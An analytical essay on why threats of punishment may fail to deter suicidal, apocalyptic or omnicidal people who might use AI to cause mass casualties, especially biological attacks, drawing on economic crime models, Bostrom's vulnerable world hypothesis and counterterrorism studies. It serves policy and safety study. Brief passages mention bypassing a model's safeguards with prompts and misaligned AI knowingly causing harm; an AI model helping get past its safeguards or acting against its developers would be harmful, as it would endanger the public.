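# The limits of deterrence against apocalyptic and suicidal misusers of AI

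## How law enforcement prevents crime, and which attackers it may not deter

Deterrence is the prevention of crime through the threat of punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) describes it as a theory of choice in which a person weighs the benefits of a crime against the risks and holds back if the risks seem too great. Police cannot guard every house or follow every citizen, so criminal law relies a good deal on deterrence.

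The threat of punishment deters only people who have something to lose. A person who means to die in an attack does not expect to stand trial for it, and a person who wants the present world to end may see little to fear in a prison sentence. Such people are rare, and very few of them have had the means to kill on a large scale, but artificial intelligence (AI) could supply some of those means. AI systems now answer expert questions and carry out long technical tasks for ordinary users, and some of their developers worry that somebody will use one to make a weapon, most likely a biological one. If fear of punishment is the main protection against such an attack, people are less protected from an attacker who does not have that fear.

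### Four ways to prevent a crime

Law enforcement has other tools besides fear, and it helps to keep them apart.

Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by making people fear what others will do to them afterwards. For example, a driver who sees a patrol car slows down to avoid a fine. This fear depends on the chance of getting caught (certainty) and the harshness of the punishment (severity). The National Institute of Justice, drawing on a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reports that certainty matters far more. Seeing a police officer is more likely to change an offender's behaviour than a new law with heavier penalties.

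Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making people expect it to fail. For example, a thief sees a heavy lock on a bicycle and walks on. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works on the same principle. Software checks an order for dangerous sequences before the manufacturer makes anything. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes this screening among the defences against biological weapons. A lock also holds against a thief who tries it anyway, and the manufacturer can refuse a dangerous order whatever the customer expected. Such measures can therefore stop people they fail to discourage, which a threat of prison cannot do.

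Incapacitation prevents an act by physically removing the person's ability to commit it, usually by detention. A burglar in prison cannot break into houses, whether or not prison frightens him. But it is hard to know whom to detain. According to the National Institute of Justice, some 2 to 5 percent of offenders commit half or more of all crimes. Locking them up early in their criminal careers might prevent a lot of crime, but researchers have tried and failed to identify them in advance.

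Disruption means stopping a plot already under way, by arrest, seizure or other intervention. For example, police who hear that a gang plans to rob a warehouse might arrest its members outside the gate.

These tools take effect at different times. Incapacitation and punishment usually come only after a crime, because a court needs something to convict the person of. Preparatory offences, which consist of planning, attempting or equipping oneself for a further crime, are a partial exception, because they allow a court to imprison a person for an attack that has not happened yet. The threat of punishment acts before a crime, but it soon loses its force if nobody is ever punished, so the system depends on catching and sentencing at least some of the people who ignored it. Denial and disruption also work before the harm.

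Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how the AI company Google DeepMind thinks about severe harm from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks). They distinguish between work by police, armies, law and social norms that makes severe harm impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and work that makes it undesirable, as when the prospect of prison puts people off. They are careful to say only that prison makes an attack unappealing "to most people".

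### Suicidal, apocalyptic and omnicidal attackers

Writers on terrorism and on AI often fail to distinguish between several kinds of attackers whom the threat of prison might not deter. A suicidal attacker intends or expects to die in the attack or immediately afterward. An apocalyptic attacker wants to bring about or hasten the end of the present world, and often expects some people to survive it. An omnicidal attacker wants to kill all or nearly all human beings. One person can be all three, but none of these traits implies the others.

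In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes the suicidal from the apocalyptic. In some attempts to bring about an apocalypse, the people involved plan to kill themselves together. In others, they expect to survive as a small elect, as members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that was omnicidal but not suicidal. It wanted to destroy humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries. The article also describes a motive that would leave no survivors. Someone who believes that human life is inevitably horrible, and that reducing suffering is all that matters, might conclude that everyone should die.

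| Attacker | Expects to die? | Wants the present world to end? | Wants all or nearly all people dead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who shoots his former boss and then himself | Yes | No | No |
| Leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, 1990s | No | Yes | They foretold the death of most people |
| RISE, 1970s | No | Yes | Yes, apart from a chosen few |
| A doomsday group that plans collective suicide | Yes | Yes | Varies |
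| Someone who wants to end all human suffering by ending human life (hypothetical) | Yes, sooner or later | Yes | Yes, without exception |

The first column probably matters most for deterrence. A long prison sentence could deter a leader who plans to rule the survivors, because it would take away that future, at least if the leader believes that courts and prisons will outlast the attack. The man who shoots his boss wants very few deaths, but no sentence can punish him once he is dead. The number of deaths an attacker wants is therefore a poor guide to whether punishment can deter them.

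Some people fit none of these descriptions and may still be hard to deter, because they do not weigh consequences consistently. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduces, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that most individual bad actors are disturbed, so their behaviour is almost by definition unpredictable and irrational. He adds that the unskilled among them might have gained the most from AI that makes mass killing easier. His concern is chiefly with lone actors, who plan and carry out an attack without direction from a group.

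The undeterred remainder is all the potential attackers whom no threatened punishment would stop. It is broader than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", which is the actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The undeterred remainder also includes suicidal people with smaller aims.

Nobody has a good count of the people who want to destroy humanity. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies terrorism and unconventional weapons, thinks most terrorists have no interest in doing so, according to George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023). Nielsen finds world-ending intent more common than one might assume, though often accompanied by serious mental illness and, luckily, incompetence. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the main academic paper on the subject, finds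 that several violent groups have shown an interest in harming humanity as a whole, but that their ambition has far exceeded their capability.

### Catastrophic AI misuse

AI can increase an attacker's capability. The usual term for this is uplift, which means how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Catastrophic AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause deaths or damage on the scale of a major epidemic or worse. Shah and colleagues observed in 2025 that most publicly known misuse involved things like political deepfakes and scam calls, which do real harm but far less than a major epidemic.

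Definitions of misuse differ on borderline cases. Shah and colleagues require that misuse go against the intent of the AI's developer, which excludes a developer who uses its own system against the public. In the essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak requires only that humans use AI to cause a national or global catastrophe.

Barak separates cyberattacks from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Cyberattacks worry him less in the long run because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. AI makes it cheap to find and fix flaws in software, and even a small hospital could have an AI agent watching its network at all hours. With physical weapons, an attacker also has to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it, all without anyone noticing. Biological weapons are the difficult case, because many people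 may already be able to get the materials and equipment, and missing knowledge is more of what holds them back. Barak doubts that AI companies can withhold that knowledge for good, because freely available models keep improving. On this view, refusals by AI models give people time to build other defences.

States, companies, groups and individuals could all misuse AI in this way. 80,000 Hours thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely than others to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and powerful governments will probably control it. But 80,000 Hours adds that a group might still get access by using prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, stealing a model, or downloading one that its developer has published.

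Ordinary crime control tolerates some failures. A city with a thousand burglaries a year can catch and punish some of the burglars, see what worked and bring the number down. With an engineered pandemic, the first failure may be the disaster itself, and convicting the culprit would not undo the deaths. Shah and colleagues treat severe risks differently from most others because nobody can wait to see them happen before deciding how to prevent them. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* describes a version of this problem in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone would be enough to devastate civilisation.

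A deterrent that would be excellent against burglary might still not be good enough against pandemics, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 100 people have the means to start a pandemic and are somewhat tempted to do it. Suppose also that the threat of punishment stops 999 out of every 1,000 such people, that each decides independently, and that anyone who isn't deterred succeeds. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. With 1,000 such people and the same deterrent, the chance is about 63 percent.

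AI could make these numbers worse. Shah and colleagues expect that it could greatly increase the number of people able to cause severe harm. It could help attackers evade surveillance, which would make punishment less certain, although it may also help the police find them. Laws, norms and monitoring take years to adapt to a new technology. An attacker who can automate the work needs fewer helpers, so presumably fewer people might lose their nerve and call the police.

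Suing the AI company instead of the attacker cannot make the company bear the full cost of a catastrophe. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which a malicious user of an AI model does $5 trillion of damage and the company behind the model is worth $800 billion. Even if the courts took the whole company, they would recover less than a sixth of the loss. The prospect of a lawsuit may still make companies more careful.

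### The argument that institutions contain misuse

How much the limits of deterrence matter depends partly on whether misuse or misaligned AI deserves more attention. Misaligned AI means an AI system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. One argument for prioritizing it is that societies have long experience with murderous people, and have built police forces, courts and intelligence agencies to deal with them, but have no comparable experience with misaligned AI. If these institutions continue to contain most misuse, misaligned AI is the larger remaining danger and deserves most of the attention.

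Several sources each support part of this argument. Shah and colleagues support its premise by judging existing institutions "fairly effective" at preventing deliberate severe harm, but they still plan against both misuse and misalignment. Barak adds that defenders could keep their advantage if they have far more computing power than attackers, though he doubts that any single cause will be to blame if AI turns out badly. Some people in AI safety argue that, because most people do not want to destroy civilisation, somebody will probably build an AI that could do so unprompted before anyone who does want to gets hold of a powerful enough AI.

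Nielsen calls the appeal to institutions the best sceptical reply to his fears and expects it to hold in the short term, but he thinks it assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard misalignment and misuse as severe dangers and see no compelling reason to expect that AI companies can prevent misuse effectively. The online post *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk* argues that AI that can do meaningful harm in the wrong hands will arrive well before AI that can do such harm through misalignment.

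## What the theory of deterrence predicts about people who expect to die or want mass death

Whether police and courts can keep containing deliberate misuse depends partly on how would-be attackers decide what to do. Economists have a standard model of such decisions, in which people weigh benefits against risks. The model is crude, but it shows fairly precisely which part of deterrence fails when an attacker expects to die and which fails when the attacker wants mass death.

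### The economic model of crime

*Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) traces the idea to two eighteenth-century thinkers, the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham's first rule for setting punishments was that they must at least outweigh the profit of the offence.

Becker (1974) restated this in economic terms in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. Criminals may have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. The benefits can be "psychic" as well as monetary, so the model also covers a man who kills for revenge or for God.

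In Entorf's example, parking at a meter costs 3 euros, the fine for not paying is 20 euros, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is therefore 2 euros, so a driver who thinks only about money will not pay the meter.

The same reasoning gives a rule for attacks. A person attacks if

qV − pS > c

Here q is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is the value the attacker places on success. The chance of punishment afterwards is p, and S is how bad that punishment would be for the attacker. The burden of trying, c, includes money, time and effort. Deterrence by punishment works by raising p or S, and deterrence by denial works mainly by lowering q. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of each quantity, so a defence the attacker doesn't know about can stop an attack without deterring it.

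In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. In practice, certainty seems to matter more, and Becker showed that the model can account for this if offenders like risk. A small chance of a severe sentence then deters them less than a large chance of a mild one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter. The cost of trying is 2 throughout.

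| Would-be attacker | V | q | p | S | qV − pS | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to live, fears prison | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40 | 8 − 12 = −4 | No |
| Expects to die | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Expects to die, will probably fail | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Expects to die, prizes mass death, will almost certainly fail | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

The attacker who expects to live does not attack, because the expected punishment of 12 is larger than the expected gain of 8. If he expects to die, prison does not deter him, so S falls to zero and the attack becomes worthwhile. But the likelihood of failure can still deter him. If locks, guards or screening cut his chance of success to 10 percent, his expected gain falls to 1, which is too small to justify the attempt.

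Someone who places a very high value on mass death is much harder to deter. When V is 1,000, even a 1 percent chance of success is worth 10, which is five times what it takes to make an attempt worthwhile. Defenders would have to push the chance of success below one in 500 to deter this person, compared with one in five for the suicidal attacker with smaller aims.

Many apocalyptic attackers want mass death but expect to live, so prison can still matter to them. With a 1 percent chance of success, such an attacker's expected gain is 10 and the expected punishment is 12, so the attack isn't worth it. With a 2 percent chance, the expected gain is 20, which outweighs the punishment and the burden of trying combined. An AI system that slightly raises the chance of success could therefore stop prison from deterring someone, without changing what that person wants. AI could also reduce the burden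 of trying. The suicidal attacker with a 10 percent chance of success gives up if that burden is 2, but goes ahead if it is 0.5.

People do not actually do these calculations. Entorf lists anger, impulsiveness and alcohol among the things that get in the way. Defenders of the model reply that people follow rules of thumb, learned through a lifetime of trial and error, that lead to roughly the same choices. That is plausible for parking and perhaps for burglary, but less convincing for mass murder, because hardly anyone has repeated experience of it to learn from. However, an attack that takes months to prepare leaves a lot of time to reconsider, so the model may fit it better than it fits a bar fight.

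### Where punishment runs out

Becker writes that if deterrence were the only aim, society could cut offences "almost at will" by making conviction nearly certain and setting every punishment above the gain. In his model, society stops short of this because of the cost. But this assumes that a punishment worse than the gain always exists. Suppose a person values mass death at 1,000, on a scale where prison counts as a punishment of 40, and the attack has an 80 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of leading to punishment. To deter this person, the punishment would have to be at least 2,660. Even if punishment were certain, it would have to be at least 798, and no court has a sentence on that scale.

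An offender is sanction-proof if the heaviest punishment available would not outweigh the gain, either because he wants the result so much or because he has so little to lose. Becker measures the cost of a prison sentence by the earnings prisoners give up and the value they place on their lost freedom and comforts. A ten-year sentence is therefore a heavier punishment for someone with good prospects than for someone who is destitute or terminally ill.

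Entorf points out that deterrence theory requires only some people to respond to threats. These "deterrable" people are neither certain to obey the law nor certain to break it. He also notes that criminologists have rather neglected the question of who belongs to this group.

Heavy punishments can also fail to limit how far an offender goes once he has decided to offend. Stigler (1974) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well take $5,000. Penalties have to keep rising with the size of the offence to discourage larger crimes, a principle economists call marginal deterrence.

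Where a single murder already brings life imprisonment or death, killing more people does not increase the sentence. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger crimes more persistently, so the chance of punishment may still rise with the number of deaths. That gives a murderer who hopes to escape some reason to kill fewer people, but it gives none to a murderer who plans to die at the scene.

Stigler's argument also implies that heavy penalties for preparatory offences can weaken deterrence of the attack itself. If a law punished making a dangerous pathogen as heavily as releasing it, someone who had already made one would face no extra punishment for releasing it. A much lighter sentence for people who stop and turn themselves in would give them a reason to do so.

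Delay also weakens the threat. Suppose the attacker who fears prison would not enter it until five years after the attack, and discounts the future by 20 percent a year. A sentence that would count as 40 today then counts as about 16. The expected punishment falls from 12 to about 5, and the attack becomes worthwhile to him.

Difficulty in establishing who carried out an attack has a similar effect. The same man would attack if he thought he had less than a 15 percent chance of being punished. A biological attack could be hard to attribute, because people may fall ill days after the release and far from where it happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, warns that AI-assisted cyberattacks may also be harder to trace, which could encourage people to attempt them.

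A large enough catastrophe might leave no courts to try anyone. The attacker would then face punishment only if the attack failed, so competent attackers would have less to fear than incompetent ones. Suppose that prison again counts as 40, and that a failed attacker has a 30 percent chance of going there. If he has an even chance of success, the expected gain is 5 and the expected punishment is 6, so he does not attack. If his chance of success is 80 percent, the expected gain is 8 and the expected punishment is 2.4, so he attacks. In the ordinary model, a more capable attacker expects to gain more but faces the same expected punishment, whereas here his expected punishment also falls.

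### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

Punishment might not be enough even if it deterred almost everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argues this with a thought experiment in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion using a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments try to ban the materials and punish possession harshly, perhaps with execution on the spot. Bostrom still expects people to destroy many cities, whether out of nihilism, for revenge or extortion, or just to see what would happen. This is the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order collapse altogether.

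The argument relies on the law of large numbers. Bostrom thinks that any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, so a large enough population will almost certainly contain a few people who do. In the model, this apocalyptic residual consists of people for whom V is so large that no feasible pS outweighs the expected gain. The first attack would also make the idea more familiar, which would make imitation more likely.

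Suppose the threat of punishment deters all but one person in a million, and each undeterred person who has the means makes one attempt, with a 20 percent chance of success. These figures are invented too.

| People with the means | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 10 million | 10 | 86% |

Heavier sentences would not change any of these rows, because the threat of punishment already deters everyone it can. Halving the undeterred share would lower the 86 percent only to 63 percent. To get back to 2 percent, society would have to make the means a hundred times rarer or each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed.

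The damage a single success would do also matters. Bostrom imagines a "moderately easy" nuclear weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and destroys part of one city. He thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after one release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Devastating civilisation with bombs would take hundreds of separate attackers, whereas one group could do it with the pathogen.

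The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is probably the assumption that people with the means to cause mass death are a random sample of humanity. Those who can make dangerous pathogens today have spent years in training, often under supervision, and most have careers and colleagues they would not want to lose. The share of them who would be undeterred could be well below one in a million. It could also be higher, if a few people acquire the skills because they want to do harm, and nobody knows which effect is larger. AI that gave untrained people the missing expertise would make the assumption more realistic. Bostrom considers it an open question whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

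### What terrorists can still lose

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) rejects the general conclusion, which many American officials and scholars reached after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that deterrence is useless against terrorists. The usual reasons given for that conclusion are that terrorists are irrational, that many are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" at which a state could retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that most terrorist groups rank their goals and choose tactics to suit them, and that deterrence requires only that costs and benefits influence their behavior enough.

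Their main proposal is to threaten the cause instead of the person. A man who will die for an independent homeland presumably cares a great deal about whether it ever exists. If a state can make that goal harder to achieve, or grant part of it and threaten to take it back, then the stronger his commitment, the more leverage the state has over him.

Trager and Zagorcheva's chief example is the Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of the aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group, and could withdraw these concessions if the group cooperated with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva also discuss the 1996 agreement between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. An Israeli bombardment that year had failed to make Hezbollah give up violence. But under the agreement Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local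 allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict up to the time they wrote.

These are bargains, and a bargain needs some outcome that both sides prefer to all-out conflict. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is impossible against a highly motivated group that wants exactly the opposite of what the state wants. They thought that few groups fit this description, and that from the American point of view only parts of al-Qaida seemed to. An omnicidal attacker fits it almost by definition. A government cannot bargain with someone who wants everybody dead by offering a homeland or a prisoner release, and such a person has no lesser goal for it to threaten.

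Trager and Zagorcheva warn that even when deterrence seems to work on such a group, the group may be holding back only while it builds the capability for a larger strike. They call this "temporary deterrence". Waiting puts the group at risk of discovery, so the delay can help a state that uses the time to search for it. But if AI models keep improving, a group that waits will also have more capable AI to help with its attack.

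Their point about timing applies more widely. A large attack takes months or years to prepare, though many discussions of deterrence focus on the suicide bomber's last moments, when nothing will frighten him. In the early stages success is a long way off, so a milder threat can be enough. An early arrest also means that S is no longer zero, because the would-be martyr goes to prison alive with nothing achieved.

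Suppose a suicidal attacker values success at 100. At the start, he has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of going to prison, which he counts as a loss of 40. His expected gain is 5 and his expected punishment is 4. The difference of 1 doesn't justify the effort of the plot, which he counts as 2, so he never begins. Once he is wearing the bomb and has an 80 percent chance of success, his expected gain is 80 and no threat will stop him. Early deterrence also fails against someone who values success at 1,000, because his expected gain at the start is 50.

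In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US defence department, Davis and Jenkins (2002) called the general idea of deterrence too limiting and too naive for the war on terrorism. But they also argued that it is a mistake to treat a terrorist organisation as a single person, because its leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logisticians, recruiters and foot soldiers have different things to lose. Osama bin Laden may have felt he had nothing to lose, but some of his wealthy backers had families, money and social standing, so the threat of prison, ruin and disgrace could deter them.

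Davis and Jenkins found that terrorists may be willing to give their lives, but not in attacks they expect to be futile. This agrees with the model, in which a low chance of success deters suicidal attackers with ordinary aims. They add that a defence with a known gap may deter nobody, because attackers will use the gap. A defence that fails at random can deter a good deal even if it fails often, because no attacker knows in advance whether he will get through. A check that catches half of all dangerous DNA orders at random might therefore deter more people than a thorough check that one manufacturer is known to skip.

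People who expect to die can also value things that will outlast them. Davis and Jenkins mention Palestinian bombers who expected their families to receive honour and money, and suggest that governments could prevent such rewards. But Trager and Zagorcheva think that threats against relatives or whole communities would in many cases have a significant chance of rallying support for the terrorists. So S is often small but not zero for a suicidal attacker, and a decent government can do little to increase it.

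Davis and Jenkins treat biological weapons as a special case. They wanted people in the Middle East to understand that an epidemic started in the United States would spread to their region and kill huge numbers there, a proposal that was controversial even within their own team. This prospect could well deter a group that claims to fight for those people, without any need for courts or police. But it would attract an omnicidal attacker, and it might not trouble an apocalyptic one who believed that his own followers would survive.

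Another reply is that hardly anyone is willing to die for a cause. Trager and Zagorcheva cite data from the political scientist Robert Pape showing 41 suicide attacks worldwide in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s, and 174 from 2000 to 2003. Even the highest rate is less than one attack a week in a world of more than six billion people. Pape also found that groups use suicide attacks in campaigns to coerce governments, and a group that wants concessions needs people to survive who can grant them. People who would die for a cause and also want to kill most of humanity must be rarer still. This is a good reason to expect few attempts, but it does not settle the matter, because one successful attempt is enough in Bostrom's pathogen example.

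The most useful reply may be that organisers and suppliers usually want to live. A plot that depends on a financier or a chemist can fail because that person fears prison. The reply is weaker for a lone actor who has an AI system to do the planning and technical work, but he still has to get materials and equipment, and the companies that sell them want to stay in business. The threat of prosecution could make a DNA manufacturer check its orders and refuse a dangerous one, which would stop a customer whom no threat could deter.

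### Deterrence for states, denial for terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar division. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want states to deter one another from racing for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state bid aggressively for such dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Much of it is deterrence by denial, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to think its project will succeed.

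They write that deterrence constrains the intent of superpowers, but for terrorists they propose limiting capabilities, which they say is in every nation's interest. They want governments to track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to rogue actors, a term they apply to small pariah states as well as terrorist groups. They also want developers to guard the files that contain the most capable models, and AI companies to detect and block malicious use, much as DNA manufacturers can refuse orders for known pathogens.

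The economic model gives good reasons for treating superpowers and terrorists differently. A superpower has a government that wants to survive and data centres that its rivals can find and damage, whereas a terrorist may have no fixed address and may not plan to survive. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that denial could work against every kind of terrorist group, including those that no punishment would deter.

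A threat against a state can restrain terrorists indirectly. Davis and Jenkins proposed that the United States threaten any government that even tolerates terrorists' efforts to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which would give such a government a strong reason to get rid of the terrorists. That threat might have worked on a state that sheltered a training camp, but it would do less to stop one person with a laptop whom the local government has never heard of.

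Hendrycks and colleagues want most of this protection in place before an attack begins. They argue that the attacker has the advantage in biology because a pathogen copies itself and spreads while researchers are still working on a cure.

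## Statistical studies of punishment, policing and counterterrorism

The economic model predicts that a suicidal attacker will disregard prison but may still give up if he expects to fail. This is hard to test directly, because there are few such attackers and researchers rarely learn of those who change their minds. Criminologists and economists have mostly studied whether ordinary crime falls when punishment becomes harsher or more likely, and a few have studied the same question for terrorism. During the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the Israeli army demolished the homes of suicide bombers to deter others, which comes close to a direct test.

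### Certainty and severity in ordinary crime

Nagin's review *Deterrence*, which followed his 2013 essay, refined his conclusion that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Punishment follows a crime only if the police catch the offender, prosecutors charge him, a court convicts him and a judge sentences him. Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first step, being caught by the police.

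One explanation is that someone who is arrested can lose his social standing and his family's good opinion, whatever a court decides later. A suicidal attacker mostly escapes these losses too, except to the extent that he cares how people will remember him.

Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment convincing, and their results differ a lot. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue court fines. In California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison, people with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with only one. But longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The other two studies looked at young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over, and neither found a convincing fall in offending,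 although the young men in one study thought that jail had become more likely.

Nagin infers that the threat of some punishment deters people, but that lengthening an already long sentence deters few or none. Mass murder already carries the longest sentences, so legislators can do little to increase them.

Entorf reports an older survey of 20 studies from various countries. In the median estimates, a 10 percent rise in the chance of punishment was associated with about 7 percent less crime, and a 10 percent rise in severity with about 4 percent less. The chance of punishment had the stronger association, but the gap is smaller than summaries of this research often suggest. These studies compared different places at one time, so it is hard to separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment.

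Entorf also describes a 2008 analysis of 700 studies that found the evidence for deterrence varied greatly by offence. It was fairly good for speeding, tax evasion and fraud, but for manslaughter the median result was zero, so roughly as many estimates pointed toward more killing as toward less. The manslaughter result is discouraging, although many killings are unplanned, unlike an attack that takes months to prepare.

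### The death penalty

If very severe punishment deterred crime especially well, studies of executions should show it. Researchers have compared American states with and without the death penalty and looked for changes in the number of murders after an execution. Some concluded that executions save many lives, some that they lead to more murders, and others that they make no difference.

The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed these studies, concluded that they do not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on the homicide rate, and advised policymakers not to use them. One problem was that no study had accounted for the severity of the prison terms murderers face if they are not executed. Those terms are usually long, often for life, so the useful question is how much the death penalty adds to the threat of prison.

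The studies also relied on guesses about what potential murderers believe their risk of execution to be. Only 15 percent of the people sentenced to death in the United States since 1976 had been executed. Even a well-informed researcher would struggle to calculate the risk for a particular murderer, and nobody had established what murderers thought it was.

The committee warned against treating its conclusion as proof that the death penalty has no effect. A study can fail to detect an effect because there is none, or because the data are too poor to reveal it. The threat of execution is unlikely to deter a suicidal attacker, who has already accepted death. An apocalyptic attacker who hopes to live in the world that follows might fear execution, but research on ordinary homicide cannot show whether he would.

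### Police on the street

Cities with more crime tend to hire more police, so a simple comparison can make it look as though police cause crime. Researchers avoid this problem by studying events that change the number of police for reasons unrelated to crime. In an extreme case, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. According to an account that Nagin cites, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less.

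Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied how police affect crime by using the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Between March 2002 and July 2003 the alert level rose from yellow to orange four times, and each time police in Washington put more officers around the National Mall. Anecdotal reports suggest that police presence there increased by about half. Klick and Tabarrok compared daily crime reports and found significantly less crime on high-alert days. Officials raised the alert level because of fears about terrorism, not local theft or assault, so the extra police probably caused the fall.

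Randomised experiments support the same conclusion. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some of these "hot spots", chosen at random. Calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 percent compared with the other hot spots.

Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence prevents it from happening. This complicates the case for certainty of punishment, because a robber who sees an officer may fear prison (deterrence by punishment) or expect the officer to stop the robbery (deterrence by denial), and researchers cannot tell which from a count of robberies. Only denial would also deter someone who expects to die. Some of the evidence for police presence may therefore apply to suicidal attackers, though nobody knows how much. It applies less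 to a person who prepares an attack alone at home, where patrols won't see him.

### Metal detectors and substitution

Good studies of counterterrorism are scarce. Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley looked for them in a 2006 review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social research. They found almost no high-quality evaluations, according to a summary from Public Safety Canada, a Canadian government department. Some of the evaluated measures showed no sign of reducing terrorism and may even have increased it.

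American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and far fewer hijackings occurred over the next three years. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with three other American policies and judged the detectors the most successful. The other policies were tighter security at embassies, the Reagan administration's "get-tough" laws on terrorism and the 1986 air strike on Libya. The laws and the air strike relied mainly on punishment, whereas a metal detector can stop an armed man at the gate whether or not he fears prison. The comparison therefore favours denial over punishment, although four policies from different years are a small sample.

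After airports installed the detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased. Enders and Sandler (1993) found this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, which analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model tracked several kinds of attack at once to see whether a fall in one kind went with a rise in another. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to other complex attacks as roughly one for one.

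CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that draws on the Campbell review, reports similar results. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, and the reviewers found no statistically significant change in attacks overall. The detectors protected aircraft, but these studies do not show that they reduced terrorism as a whole.

Substitution can also make attacks deadlier. According to an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead of protected buildings may have carried out fewer attacks but caused more human suffering.

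Ordinary criminals seem to substitute less than terrorists do. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing that found no material shift of crime to neighbouring streets, and in some of the evaluations crime fell on those streets too. Perhaps much street crime depends on an easy opportunity, while a terrorist group still has a campaign to pursue when one method becomes too difficult.

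The value of a defence against catastrophic attacks depends largely on what the attacker can switch to. If someone who wanted to start an epidemic cannot obtain a pathogen and shoots people instead, the result is terrible, but far fewer people die and the defence has still prevented a catastrophe. The defence fails if he can get the same weapon another way, for example by switching from a well-guarded AI model to an unguarded one.

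### Deterrence and backlash

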